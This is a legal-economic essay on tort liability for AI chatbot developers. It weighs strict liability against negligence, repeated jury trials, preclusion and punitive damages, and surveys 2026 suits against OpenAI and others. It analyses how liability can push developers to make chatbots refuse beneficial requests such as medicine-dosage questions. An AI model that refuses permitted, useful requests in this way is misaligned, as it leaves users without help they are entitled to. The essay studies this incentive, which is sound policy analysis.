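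The effect may be stronger on what a model will say than on whether a company releases it. Suppose people ask a chatbot a million questions a year about safe doses of a common medicine. Each answer is worth $20 to the person who asked and earns the developer $2. One answer a year helps someone harm himself, and that harm is valued at $10 million. The answers are worth $20 million a year to users and do $10 million of harm, so the chatbot should give them. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to earn $2 million and pay $10 million, so it would make the chatbot refuse. A court applying negligence correctly would find answering reasonable, and the developer would owe nothing.

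Shavell, like Weil, would keep strict liability and reward these benefits with subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that even a large general subsidy would still leave the developer a reason to refuse particular requests. In the dosage example, refusing saves the developer $8 million whether or not the government has given it $1 billion for research. A subsidy would remove that reason only if it paid more than $8 for each dosage answer, with a different rate for every other kind of question. Legislatures are unlikely to set all these rates, and may not be able to.

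This does not mean that developers should never be liable for misuse, a view Ramakrishnan calls indefensible. The dosage example assumes that the developer has no sensible way to tell a worried parent from someone planning to hurt himself. If monitoring could detect strong signs of distress at little cost, a developer that didn't use it would be careless, and Ramakrishnan would want the family to have a claim. Strict liability would also give the developer a reason to invent better ways of spotting dangerous users, while negligence mainly rewards it for using methods that courts already know about.

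Negligence liability can also make developers too cautious, since they may have to defend, settle or lose cases in which they behaved reasonably. Ramakrishnan proposes that judges dismiss some categories of claim before a jury hears them. Courts have held, for instance, that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid driving licences. A similar ruling might protect a developer whose model taught programming to a thief. A broader ruling would also protect more developers that ignored cheap precautions, so judges would have to define these categories narrowly.

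New products face a further disadvantage. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* argues that courts have more trouble judging new technologies than familiar ones, and that a new product may be safer overall while creating a new kind of risk. If a diagnostic chatbot saved 30 patients a year whom doctors would have missed, and killed four whom doctors would have saved, the families of the four could sue. The 30 survivors would have no part in the case and might not know that the chatbot had saved them. A negligence jury could hear about them, but under strict liability the developer would pay for the four deaths, with no reduction for the lives saved.

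### The uneasy case for product liability

In *The Uneasy Case*, Polinsky and Shavell weigh the benefits of product liability against its costs and doubt that it is worth having for many widely sold products. They estimate that plaintiffs filed about 79,000 product liability cases in American courts in 2006. Unlike Ball's argument, theirs does not rely on jury mistakes and would hold even if courts applied the law without bias and measured damages without systematic error.

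They start from what firms would do without liability. Customers avoid products they know are dangerous, and regulators set safety rules for cars, medicines and food. If either pressure would have led the developer to run its $60 million programme anyway, suits would prevent no injuries and would only add legal costs. Liability had not measurably increased the safety of any of the several widely sold products that researchers had studied.

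They find the other benefits limited too. Liability raises the prices of dangerous products, which can discourage people from buying them, but this helps only if buyers misjudge the danger. Liability also compensates victims, but insurance often covers some or all of their losses already. For each dollar that victims receive, the two sides together spend an average of more than a dollar on legal expenses.

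That ratio weakens the case for liability in the example above. If lawyers cost one dollar for each dollar of damages, the four suits would generate $20 million in legal costs, exactly what the programme saves. At a slightly higher ratio, liability would do more harm than good. But if the programme cost $30 million and prevented the same injuries, society would still be $30 million better off with liability. The average comes from litigation over many kinds of products, and suits against chatbot developers could cost more or less.

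It is doubtful how far the argument applies to frontier AI. Developers have a reputation to protect, because chatbots are widely sold and journalists report their failures. The argument would still cover chatbots if they were classed as services, because the authors say their method works for services too. But their conclusion concerns products for which both market forces and regulation are strong, and the disclosure statutes in California and New York do not set detailed safety standards for chatbots as regulators do for cars.

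They also accept that the case for liability is stronger when a firm injures people who are not its customers. If an oil spill ruins fishermen's catch, they cannot punish the oil company by buying less from it. Adams and the victims of the two shootings were in the same position, so the article's reasoning supports their families' suits more than the Wan family's. The difference is one of degree, since some customers will also leave a company whose product has hurt a stranger.

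Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied to Polinsky and Shavell in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*, disputing the claim that liability adds little to safety and compensation. They also objected that the cost-benefit comparison leaves out tort law's other purposes, such as accountability. Polinsky and Shavell answered that scepticism about product liability was still justified.

Part of this disagreement is about evidence. A study may fail to detect an effect on safety because there is none, or because the data are too poor. Studies of a few familiar products also reveal little about a technology that changes every few months and whose makers know much more about its dangers than their customers do. The objection about accountability is harder to test. The original article leaves fairness out of its calculation, as economists usually do, though it concedes that fairness belongs there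 in principle if people value it. Anyone who thinks the Adams family is owed an answer in court will count that answer as a benefit, which could justify some suits that cost more than the harm they deter.

Polinsky and Shavell did not call for immediate changes to the law, and their argument gives little reason to bar suits against AI developers now. It would be stronger if Congress created an agency that could keep an unsafe model off the market. Suits by users over ordinary chatbot errors would then add less to safety, while suits by strangers would remain easier to justify.

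## Whether repeated trials correct errors or multiply them

The repeated-suits objection assumes that each new jury judges the developer's conduct afresh. That is true after the developer wins a case, but not always after it loses one. A plaintiff who took no part in the first trial had no chance to argue her case there, so a court will not hold her to the result. The developer did have that chance, so a court may hold it to a finding against it.

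### How one verdict affects the next

In the leading case on issue preclusion, *Parklane Hosiery Co. v. Shore*, a shareholder named Shore sued the company, alleging that it had issued a false and misleading statement about a merger, according to Casebriefs' summary. The Securities and Exchange Commission had already sued over the same statement and won. In 1979 the Supreme Court let Shore rely on that result, so Parklane could not argue again that the statement was accurate. If Parklane had beaten the Commission, Shore could still have argued that the statement was misleading.

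Casebriefs notes that the Court gave trial judges broad discretion within two limits. A judge should refuse to apply the earlier finding if the plaintiff could easily have joined the first suit, because otherwise people would wait for somebody else to win before suing. A judge should also refuse if the result would be unfair to the defendant. For example, a developer might spend little on defending a $30,000 claim, lose, and then face the same finding in a $50 million one. In another example, which the Court borrowed from the law professor Brainerd Currie, a railway accident injures 50 passengers, who sue one at a time. The railway wins the first 25 cases and loses the 26th. Letting the remaining 24 passengers win automatically would give one verdict more weight than the 25 before it.

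*Parklane* governs federal courts, and states make their own rules. In 1942, California, where a judge is coordinating the ChatGPT cases, dropped the requirement that both sides must have been parties to the first case. Even there, preclusion applies only if a court actually decided the same question. A settlement normally decides nothing, so a developer can avoid preclusion by settling before judgment. If a jury found the design of Soelberg's chatbot defective, his own estate might be able to rely on that finding, but it would still have to prove that the design caused his suicide. A finding about one version of a model may also prove little about the next version.

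### Twenty trials of a careful developer

Suppose a developer took reasonable care and faces 20 suits over one design. Each jury decides independently and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly finding for the plaintiff. The developer's chance of winning all 20 cases is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 per cent, so it has about an 88 per cent chance of losing at least once.

On average, though, the developer would lose only two of the 20 cases (20 × 0.1), which would cost it $10 million. If one jury decided all 20 claims together, with the same 10 per cent chance of error, the expected number of losses would also be two. But the single trial would carry a 10 per cent chance of losing all 20 claims and owing $100 million, whereas the chance of losing six or more separate trials is about 1 per cent.

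Preclusion changes the average number of losses as well as the spread. If the first loss bound the developer in every later case, then after ten trials it would have a 65 per cent chance of having lost at least once, and so of losing every case after that. The expected number of losses over all 20 trials would be about 12. The limit in Currie's example removes most of the increase. If judges allowed preclusion only when the developer had not already won a case, a loss would bind the developer only if it came in the first trial, and the expected number of losses would be 3.7.

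| How the 20 claims are decided | Expected losses | Expected damages | Chance of losing all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trials, no preclusion | 2 | $10 million | Almost zero |
| One trial for all | 2 | $10 million | 10% |
| First loss binds all later cases | 12.1 | $60 million | 10% |
| A loss binds only if no win came before it | 3.7 | $19 million | 10% |

Preclusion looks much better if the developer was careless. Suppose juries are also right 90 per cent of the time in that case. With separate trials, two of the 20 victims would on average recover nothing. If the first loss bound the developer in later suits, almost all 20 would recover, usually after a single trial. But a judge deciding whether to apply the rule does not know whether the developer was careful. In Currie's example, the earlier verdicts are evidence on that question, since 25 wins in 26 trials suggest that the railway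 was careful.

Repeated trials therefore do not multiply errors unless preclusion makes one mistaken verdict binding in later suits, but they do multiply legal costs. If each trial cost the developer $3 million to defend, 20 trials would cost it $60 million, six times what it would expect to pay in mistaken verdicts.

### One jury for an industry

The difference in spread was central to Posner (1995), *In the Matter of Rhone-Poulenc Rorer Incorporated*, a decision of the federal appeals court in Chicago. In the early 1980s, clotting products made from donated blood had infected thousands of haemophiliacs with HIV. About 400 people had filed some 300 suits against the manufacturers, who had won 12 of the 13 cases that had gone to trial. The trial judge, John Grady, planned to let one jury decide for all the infected haemophiliacs whether the manufacturers had been negligent. If it found negligence,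 each victim would rely on that finding, through issue preclusion, in a separate suit at home.

Posner compared the two arrangements using rough guesses. With separate trials, the manufacturers might lose 25 cases and pay $125 million. If a single jury found against them, they might face 5,000 claims and $25 billion in liability. He expected them to settle rather than risk bankruptcy, even if they had done nothing wrong. He thought it better to let many juries decide, because their verdicts would reflect "a much larger and more diverse sample of decision-makers". The court voted two to one to order Grady to abandon the plan.

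Posner's comparison overstates the effect of using one jury. The $25 billion is 200 times the $125 million, but much of the gap comes from assuming 5,000 plaintiffs instead of 300. If all 5,000 had sued separately and lost at the rate he assumed, the manufacturers would still have paid about $2.1 billion, so the single jury accounts for only a twelvefold difference. If the manufacturers had been careless, the additional claims would have been a benefit of Grady's plan.

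He also admitted that he was relying on a short record. If plaintiffs had had a 30 per cent chance of winning each trial, the manufacturers would still have had about a 6 per cent chance of winning at least 12 of 13. The first cases to reach trial may also not have been typical.

Judge Ilana Rovner pointed out in dissent that almost every large class action puts pressure on defendants to settle. She added that a finding of negligence would not have ended these cases. The manufacturers could still have disputed causation or argued that a victim had sued too late, and they could have settled at that stage. In her view, a preference for many juries was a reason to amend the rule on class actions, not to override it in one case.

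Posner raised two further objections to Grady's plan that would matter for AI developers. He wrote that the jury would have had to apply a blend of the negligence laws of 51 jurisdictions, which was the law of none of them. He also thought that later juries, in deciding causation, would have to re-examine what the first jury had found, contrary to the Seventh Amendment. Woolley, in *Mass Tort Litigation and the Seventh Amendment Reexamination Clause*, describes that argument as placing "crippling limits" on splitting mass injury cases into stages. But the amendment does not apply in state courts, so it would not restrict the judge coordinating the ChatGPT cases.

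Posner accepted that one jury's findings of fact could bind a manufacturer in other states that allowed it, as long as the findings did not depend on a state's definition of negligence. One example is the date the manufacturer learned of the danger. A jury might likewise decide when OpenAI learned that its model was agreeing with delusional users, and plaintiffs in several states could use that date. A finding that OpenAI had behaved unreasonably under California law would be harder to use in Florida.

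His reasoning assumes that each victim has enough at stake to sue alone. The families in the chatbot death cases do, but the small businesses in the earlier example each lost only $2,000 to a faulty accounting tool. If they cannot sue together, no jury will hear any of their claims.

A class action also lets a defendant's victory bind people who did not take part in the trial. After winning a case over alleged price-fixing in sulphuric acid, a group of companies asked the Seventh Circuit (2012) to dissolve the class only if it reversed their victory. They wanted a win to bind every class member, but hoped to fight the members one by one after a loss. A single jury can also err in the defendant's favour. Stier's *Jackpot Justice* (2007) argues that having one jury decide every claim in a Florida suit on behalf of 700,000 smokers could give a windfall to whichever side that jury happened to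 favour.

### How a vague standard changes the developer's care

The 20-trial example treats the developer's care as fixed. In practice, a developer that expects courts to make mistakes will adjust its spending on safety. Calfee and Craswell worked out how in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a paper for the Federal Trade Commission that preceded their article *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

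Say that a developer spends x dollars on care, that H(x) is the harm its product should then be expected to do, and that q(x) is the chance that a jury finds it negligent. If a negligent developer pays for all the harm, its expected cost is

x + q(x)·H(x).

At the efficient level of care, spending one more dollar on care prevents one dollar of harm. If the developer has only a probability q of having to pay for harm, that dollar of care saves it only q dollars on average, which gives it a reason to spend too little. But the extra care also makes the developer look more careful, which lowers q for all the harm that remains and gives it a reason to spend too much.

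Which effect is stronger depends on how much juries disagree. Suppose the efficient amount to spend on precautions is $60 million, which leaves $20 million of harm, and half of all juries would demand more spending.

If the spending on care that juries require is spread evenly between $55 million and $65 million, an extra $1 million of care cuts the developer's chance of liability by 10 percentage points. That saves the developer $2 million in expected damages, plus about $500,000 from the harm prevented, so it spends more than $60 million. If it spends $65 million, no jury would find it liable.

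If juries' demands are spread evenly between $20 million and $100 million, an extra $1 million spent on care cuts the chance of liability by only 1.25 points. The developer saves $250,000 plus about $500,000, which is less than the $1 million it spends. It will therefore take less care than is efficient, even though juries are right on average in both cases.

Schwartz (1998) concludes in *Legal Error*, a survey of this research, that too much care is the usual result unless juries' views vary a great deal. Their views may well vary that much for frontier AI, where experts disagree about how much testing is enough. Calfee and Craswell also found that, even when juries' errors are balanced, too little care is most likely when the efficient precautions remove almost all the risk. The remaining harm is then small, so a developer gains little by taking extra care to avoid liability for it. A risk-averse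 developer, as one facing a ruinous judgment might be, has a stronger incentive to take too much care.

The result also depends on how courts handle causation. Schwartz reports an example from law professor Marcel Kahan in which a cricket club builds a ten-foot fence, the efficient height, but the court wrongly requires eleven feet. If the club must pay only for injuries that an eleven-foot fence would have prevented, it leaves the fence at ten feet, because paying for those few injuries costs less than adding a foot. Under this rule, a vague standard can lead to too little care but never to too much.

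Courts can apply that rule when they can tell what the missing precaution would have done. In the Wan case, the parents name a particular guardrail, so a jury could ask whether it would have stopped the advice about her medicine. If the complaint is that a developer should have tested for ten weeks instead of two, nobody may know what the extra testing would have found. Schwartz thinks that when the question is this hard to answer, courts often ignore it and make the defendant pay for everything. Worries about excessive caution are therefore strongest when a plaintiff claims that a developer's work was not thorough enough in general.

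When a precaution is all or nothing, jury errors in either direction weaken the incentive to take it. The $60 million programme in the earlier example cut annual harm from $100 million to $20 million. If juries are wrong 10 per cent of the time, a developer pays $62 million a year with the programme, including $2 million in mistaken verdicts, and $90 million without it. Skipping the programme would become cheaper only if juries were wrong more than a third of the time.

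Schwartz found almost no evidence on how often courts make such errors or how firms respond to them. Theory does suggest that firms would dislike vagueness. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), the researchers' own summary, reports that more uncertainty harms firms when worse behaviour is more likely to lead to enforcement. Injury suits often work this way, since lawyers on contingency fees prefer strong cases.

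### Errors that juries share

Twenty juries can correct one another's random mistakes, but not a bias that most of them share. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was, could be one. Jurors in the Tumbler Ridge cases will know that the account OpenAI closed belonged to someone who later committed murder. The staff who reviewed it in June 2025 did not know that, and they presumably saw many similar accounts whose owners never hurt anyone. If hindsight raised the chance of a wrong verdict from 10 to 30 per cent, the careful developer would expect to lose six of its 20 cases instead of two. More trials would repeat the pattern, and observers might mistake it for a consensus that the developer was careless.

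It can be reasonable to treat an accident as evidence of carelessness. Suppose half of all developers run the safety programme that cuts serious injuries from 20 a year to four. Five in every six injuries would then come from a developer without it. If the programme cut injuries only from 20 to 16, the figure would be five in nine, so an injury would be weak evidence of carelessness. Pelled, in *Tort Liability, Court Errors and Rational Hindsight Bias*, finds that when precautions are less effective, uncertainty already makes injurers too careful, and that courts make this worse by inferring fault from the accident. Ramakrishnan's proposal to accept a malfunction as evidence of carelessness is therefore safest for failures that ordinary testing usually prevents.

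### Settlements after the first verdict

Most claims settle, so verdicts matter largely because they shape what the two sides expect from a trial. If plaintiffs have won one trial in 13, as in the haemophilia litigation, a $5 million claim is worth about $385,000 before legal costs. A record of only one or two trials is a much poorer guide to a claim's value.

Suppose lawyers on both sides think the developer in the 20-trial example is equally likely to be careful, in which case it loses 10 per cent of trials, or careless, in which case it loses 90 per cent. Before any trial, each $5 million claim is worth $2.5 million. If the first plaintiff wins, the developer looks 90 per cent likely to be careless, and each remaining claim is worth $4.1 million. If the developer wins, the value of each remaining claim falls to $0.9 million.

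If the sides then settle the other 19 claims at those prices, a careful developer pays about $24 million on average, compared with $10 million if every case went to trial. A careless one pays about $76 million instead of $90 million. Settling this early therefore reduces how much more a careless developer pays than a careful one. Another trial or two would usually correct a mistaken first verdict, since one win and one loss would return each claim to $2.5 million. Each side can also distort the record by choosing which cases go to trial. Plaintiffs' lawyers want to try their most sympathetic case first, and a developer can settle the strongest claims against it and try the weakest.

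### Several punishments for one decision

Punitive damages are different because a correct verdict can still add to an excessive total. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle claims against its customer, Curtis Campbell, for $50,000 and assured him that his assets were safe. A jury then found him liable for more than three times that sum. Campbell and his wife sued the insurer and introduced evidence about its business practices in many states over 20 years, most of it unrelated to claims like theirs. Their award was $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages.

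The Utah Supreme Court had defended the award partly on the ground that the insurer would face punishment in at most one of every 50,000 cases. This reasoning resembles Polinsky and Shavell's argument for raising damages when most victims do not sue. The U.S. Supreme Court held the award unconstitutional and warned that punishing a company for its treatment of other people could lead to several punitive awards for the same conduct, because those people could still bring their own suits.

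The U.S. Supreme Court turned that warning into a rule four years later in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), a case about a $79.5 million punitive award to a smoker's widow. Under the rule, jurors can consider harm to other people but can't punish the company for it, and they may find that distinction hard to apply. JD Supra advises companies to ask the judge for an instruction explaining the difference, because a company that doesn't ask may lose the right to raise the issue on appeal.

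If jurors follow the instruction, 20 punitive awards don't have to punish the developer 20 times for the same decision. Suppose a reckless decision injures 20 people, and each jury awards $5 million in compensation and another $5 million to punish the developer for that plaintiff's injury. The developer then pays $100 million in punitive damages for $100 million of harm. But if each jury sets its award to punish the whole decision, the developer is punished for it 20 times.

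*State Farm* usually limits punitive awards to less than ten times the compensation, which also restricts the total. The Court added that when the compensation is large, an award about equal to it might be the most the Constitution allows. At nine times the compensation, the 20 awards could still reach $900 million. States keep broad discretion below the constitutional limit (Congressional Research Service, 2007), and neither case requires a jury to subtract what earlier juries awarded.

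Damages multipliers need particular care when the standard of conduct is vague. Calfee and Craswell showed that if a negligent firm must pay for all the harm, the correct multiplier is always smaller than the usual formula, one divided by the chance of liability, and can be less than one. Craswell's *Deterrence and Damages* (1999) later found that the usual formula often fails to give the best deterrent.

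### When the complaints hold

The complaint about inconsistent verdicts is weak when many juries hear separate claims, their errors are independent, and no single loss binds the developer. Some verdicts will contradict one another, but total damages will be close to what they would be if every jury gave the average award, and much easier to insure. The developer still pays for some mistaken verdicts, though its defense costs may be much greater.

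The complaint is stronger if judges give an early loss too much weight, if most juries lean the same way, or if both sides settle because of one or two verdicts. It is also stronger if a single judgment could bankrupt the developer, because a firm that has failed cannot benefit from later verdicts in its favour. Vagueness is a separate problem, because even perfectly balanced errors can lead a developer to refuse too many requests or to test too little.

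The objection to repeated punishment holds when several juries each punish the developer for the whole of one decision. It does not apply to compensation, or to punitive awards that juries limit to the harm done to the plaintiff in that case. It also should not apply to a developer that took reasonable care, unless a jury makes a serious mistake, because punitive damages require especially bad conduct.

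## What mass litigation has done in practice

The calculations so far used invented numbers of suits. The record of suits against AI developers is short, and no jury appears to have reached a verdict in an injury case against one by early December 2026. Mass litigation over a weedkiller, social media, medical implants and vaccines has gone further through the courts, and researchers have measured some of its effects.

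### Suits against AI developers

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, was the first to face several injury suits over a chatbot. By November 2025 parents had brought five, in federal courts in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks AI litigation. All five claimed strict liability and negligence, and also named Google as a defendant. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with the families on undisclosed terms. The settlement cancelled the *Garcia* trial, set for November 2026, which might have been the first over a death linked to a chatbot. The judge in the Texas case had already sent it to private arbitration in April 2025.

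The tracker also offers an early test of Volokh's prediction that libel claims against chatbots would multiply. More than two years after the first defamation suit, it listed six. A Georgia judge had ruled for OpenAI in one, Meta had settled another, and a federal judge had sent a third to arbitration. The other three, all against Google, were at an early stage.

Injury suits against OpenAI have grown faster. In November 2025 plaintiffs' lawyers asked the California courts to coordinate eight of the suits. They argued that coordination would avoid duplicated work and "the prospect of inconsistent rulings", which is also one of the critics' complaints. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that four more cases joined before the judge ruled. He left out a thirteenth because he had no evidence that its lawyers had given proper notice. The parents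 of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, opposed coordination, as did the bank suing for the Adams estate. The judge also froze all twelve cases until the courts appointed a trial judge, so coordination initially delayed them.

By July, OpenAI faced about two dozen suits alleging that ChatGPT had led people to kill or harm themselves. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more suits and that the litigation could last for years. By about then, nineteen suits had formally joined the California proceeding, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*.

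One judge can now answer several disputed questions for all the coordinated cases. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) lists the main ones: whether ChatGPT is a product or, in the words of OpenAI's filings, a "software-based service"; whether the statute that protects websites from liability for their users' posts also protects chatbots; and whether a chatbot's output counts as speech under the Constitution. The judge's answers will not bind the federal courts hearing the Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge cases. OpenAI also disputes the facts. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reported that in the Raine case the company blamed, among other things, the boy's own "misuse" of ChatGPT.

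| Month in 2026 | Suits against OpenAI |
|---|---|
| February | 12 suits coordinated in California |
| April | 7 by families of Tumbler Ridge victims |
| June | Florida |
| July | About two dozen private suits over suicide and self-harm |
| September | 30 more over Tumbler Ridge |
| October | 8 by other states, 4 by individuals, 1 proposed class action |
| November | Oregon |

### One shooting, 37 claims

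The Tumbler Ridge cases come closest to the situation the critics describe, in which many people sue over one decision. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reported that the families of seven victims sued in April. The Guardian (2026) reported that other victims filed 30 more suits on 2 September, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* put the total at 37. The attacker killed eight people and injured 27, so there are about as many claims as casualties. But many of the new plaintiffs are witnesses, and how many of them can recover will depend on how far the court allows claims for emotional harm without physical injury.

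The central complaint in all these suits is that OpenAI did not alert the police when it closed the attacker's first account. The September plaintiffs add that the company's safety team recommended alerting them, but that public relations officials, including its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, overruled the team. If a jury believed this, it could conclude that OpenAI deliberately chose not to report the attacker, rather than misjudged the threshold for reporting, which would strengthen a case for punitive damages. With 37 claims, several juries could then each punish OpenAI in full for the same decision.

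Some of these suits might have been avoidable. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for the September filings, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province and a school district have since sued OpenAI for negligence.

The litigation has also produced information that a settlement would probably have kept private. On 3 December, Judge Corley let the parties redact only weapons instructions and a name from the complaints and ordered them to file the rest publicly by 8 December, Infobae reported. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that she called ChatGPT's responses to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems "a central issue". The public should therefore learn something about how the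 model behaved, as well as how OpenAI handled the account. The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI was careless.

### States as plaintiffs

In October the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI on the same day. They used the same outside lawyers and long identical passages, but each filed in a court of their own state. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that, with Florida's earlier suit, nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims in parallel. Oregon's suit brings the number to ten. The state suits fit premise 2 of the objection better than the private suits in California, where one judge handles the pretrial work.

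Most of the October claims are not tort claims, however. The states mainly allege that OpenAI misled the public, and parents in particular, about how safe ChatGPT was. Several of their arguments resemble those that states made against Meta over social media. After OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, Iowa also brought a count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. Limiting negligence and product liability would leave suits for deceptive marketing largely unaffected.

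Oregon's suit adds claims of negligence and public nuisance. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), an account hostile to the suit, reports that the state claims at least $2.035 billion, plus penalties for each wilful breach of its trade practices law. The state based the sum on the number of Oregon children who use ChatGPT or have access to it. That is a weak measure of harm, because most of those children have presumably not been injured.

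### Users and revenue

The counts add up to roughly 70 private suits against OpenAI. According to the plaintiffs' petition in California, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, including 67.7 million in the United States. That is about one private suit for every ten million weekly users. Excluding the Tumbler Ridge claims, which people in Canada brought, there is about one for every two million American users. Both rates are very low, but they are a poor measure of how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because most injured people never sue.

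The private suits are also small relative to OpenAI's revenue. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. If each of the 70 suits cost OpenAI $5 million, the total would be $350 million, or less than 2 per cent of that revenue.

The states' claims could be far more expensive. Oregon's minimum claim is about $2 billion, and the state has a little over 1 per cent of the country's population. The same amount per person nationwide would be about $160 billion. States rarely collect what they first ask for, but a developer worried about its survival still seems to have more to fear from a few public plaintiffs than from a hundred families.

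### Roundup

Roundup is the critics' best-developed example of repeated suits over one product. Hyperdimensional writes that 154,000 other lawsuits followed Dewayne Johnson's and that they cost Monsanto and its parent company, Bayer, more than $10 billion. The scale is about right, but not all of these were lawsuits, since Bayer's totals include claims that people never filed in court. By early 2025 Bayer counted about 181,000 claims and had settled or found ineligible about 114,000 of them. Spread over those resolved claims, $10 billion comes to about $88,000 each, a small fraction of what Johnson won.

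Judges also cut the largest awards heavily. Johnson's jury gave him $39 million in compensation and $250 million in punitive damages. Within three months the trial judge reduced the punitive damages to match the compensation, which left a total of $78.5 million. In 2020 an appeals court lowered the compensation to about $10 million, largely because Johnson could recover for future suffering only over the short time he was expected to live. It reduced the punitive damages to the same amount. In another case, a California jury awarded a married couple more than $2 billion, and the judge reduced it to $87 million. Estimates of a developer's expected liability based on headlines about verdicts would therefore be far too high.

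Juries have disagreed about the same weedkiller, much as separate juries did in the haemophilia litigation in Posner's opinion. Monsanto lost the first three trials, in 2018 and 2019. Bayer then won nine in a row before losing several in late 2023 and early 2024, one of them for $2.25 billion. In 2025 Bayer said it had won 17 of the last 25. As Posner hoped, no single verdict settled the matter, but after several years and billions of dollars the companies and the plaintiffs still disagreed about what a claim was worth.

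Ball uses Roundup to argue that juries override experts. He writes that the European Commission, the World Health Organization and the Environmental Protection Agency all consider glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, unlikely to cause cancer. This is incomplete, because in 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The litigation grew out of that classification. A year later, a joint expert meeting of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer through diet. Ball probably had this finding in mind.

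The cancer agency asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while the joint meeting asked whether the traces in food are dangerous. Neither assessed the risk to a groundskeeper whose hose soaks him in the product. The American agency has consistently found that the product is unlikely to cause cancer, but a federal appeals court held in 2022 that it had not properly supported that conclusion. Most regulators still side with Ball, so a jury that finds for the plaintiff is rejecting the majority view. But it is choosing between experts who disagree, which is less absurd than his account suggests.

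Bayer's response supports premise 4. It announced in 2021 that it would replace glyphosate in the products it sells to American gardeners, and said the reason was litigation risk, not safety. Farmers can still buy glyphosate, although Bayer's chief executive warned in 2025 that the company might stop making it. If the regulators are right, gardeners lost a useful product for no gain in safety. In February 2026 Monsanto proposed a class settlement of up to $7.25 billion to cover current and future claims.

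Monsanto's main legal defence is that federal law blocks these suits. In January 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Monsanto v. Durnell*, in which a Missouri jury awarded $1.25 million to a man who said the company should have warned him about cancer. Federal pesticide law bars states from adding to its labelling requirements. Monsanto argues that a jury therefore cannot demand a warning that the Environmental Protection Agency did not require when it approved the label. AI developers currently have no equivalent argument, because no federal agency approves chatbot warnings.

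Plaintiffs also prove causation differently in the Roundup and ChatGPT cases. Examining a patient's lymphoma can't show what caused it, so each Roundup jury has to weigh studies of large groups. In the ChatGPT cases, jurors can read transcripts of what the chatbot told Soelberg or Wan. They still have to decide whether the person would have acted the same way without it, but they have better evidence of the defendant's part. There may also be fewer claims over any one chatbot design, because developers replace their models every year or so and a retired model causes no new injuries, whereas Roundup was on sale for decades.

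### Social media on trial

The suits against social media companies resemble the AI cases more closely, and some of the same lawyers are bringing them. Rachel Lanier, now co-lead counsel in the ChatGPT proceeding, helped lead the trial team in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a Los Angeles case about harm to a young user. The jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube, including punitive damages. Within hours of that verdict, a Santa Fe jury found against Meta in a suit by the state of New Mexico. Both verdicts came in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

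New Mexico, the public plaintiff, won far more than the private one. The jury awarded the state $375 million, and in August a judge added more than $500 million and ordered Meta to overhaul its products for young users, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* (2026). Meta is appealing both cases. Later in August, it settled with a group of states whose demands Meta had said in court exceeded $1 trillion, close to the company's market value.

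Thousands of other claims are pending in federal court against Meta, YouTube's owner and other platforms. Judges handle this many claims by first trying a few representative cases, called bellwethers, so that both sides can estimate what the rest are worth. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won as much as K.G.M., the companies would owe $12 billion, but that figure may overstate the total because the average Roundup settlement was far smaller than Johnson's award.

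These cases only partly support the critics. Lawyers who succeed against one technology do move quickly to the next, as Ball predicted. But a company can lose twice in a day and face a $1 trillion demand without withdrawing its product. Meta still runs Facebook and Instagram, and the main change so far is a court order to make them safer for children. However, Meta is extremely profitable, and a small chatbot company in the same position might have closed.

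### What reaches the injured

The critics' claim about legal costs is easier to check. Frazier and Thierer's R Street essay says that 70 to 80 cents of every dollar of tort costs pays for lawyers and administration. That would mean spending between $2.33 and $4 for each dollar that an injured person receives. The main studies give lower figures:

- The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that campaigns against lawsuits, published an estimate in 2022 that 53 cents of each dollar reached claimants, which leaves 47 for everything else.
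- Tillinghast-Towers Perrin, a firm of actuaries, estimated in 2003 that 46 cents did.
- RAND researchers found in 2005 that people injured by asbestos had received about 42 cents of each dollar spent on that litigation.

Overhead on these estimates is between 47 and 58 cents, which agrees with Polinsky and Shavell's ratio of slightly more than a dollar of legal expense for each dollar received. The actuaries also calculated that only 22 cents went to victims' economic losses, such as wages and medical bills. Overhead is near 78 cents only if one counts payments for pain and suffering as part of it.

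About half the money is still a lot to spend on deciding who owes what. Early AI cases could well cost more than average, since both sides must hire experts to argue about design choices that no appeal court has considered. The share spent this way should fall if later cases can reuse the evidence, which is one purpose of coordinating them.

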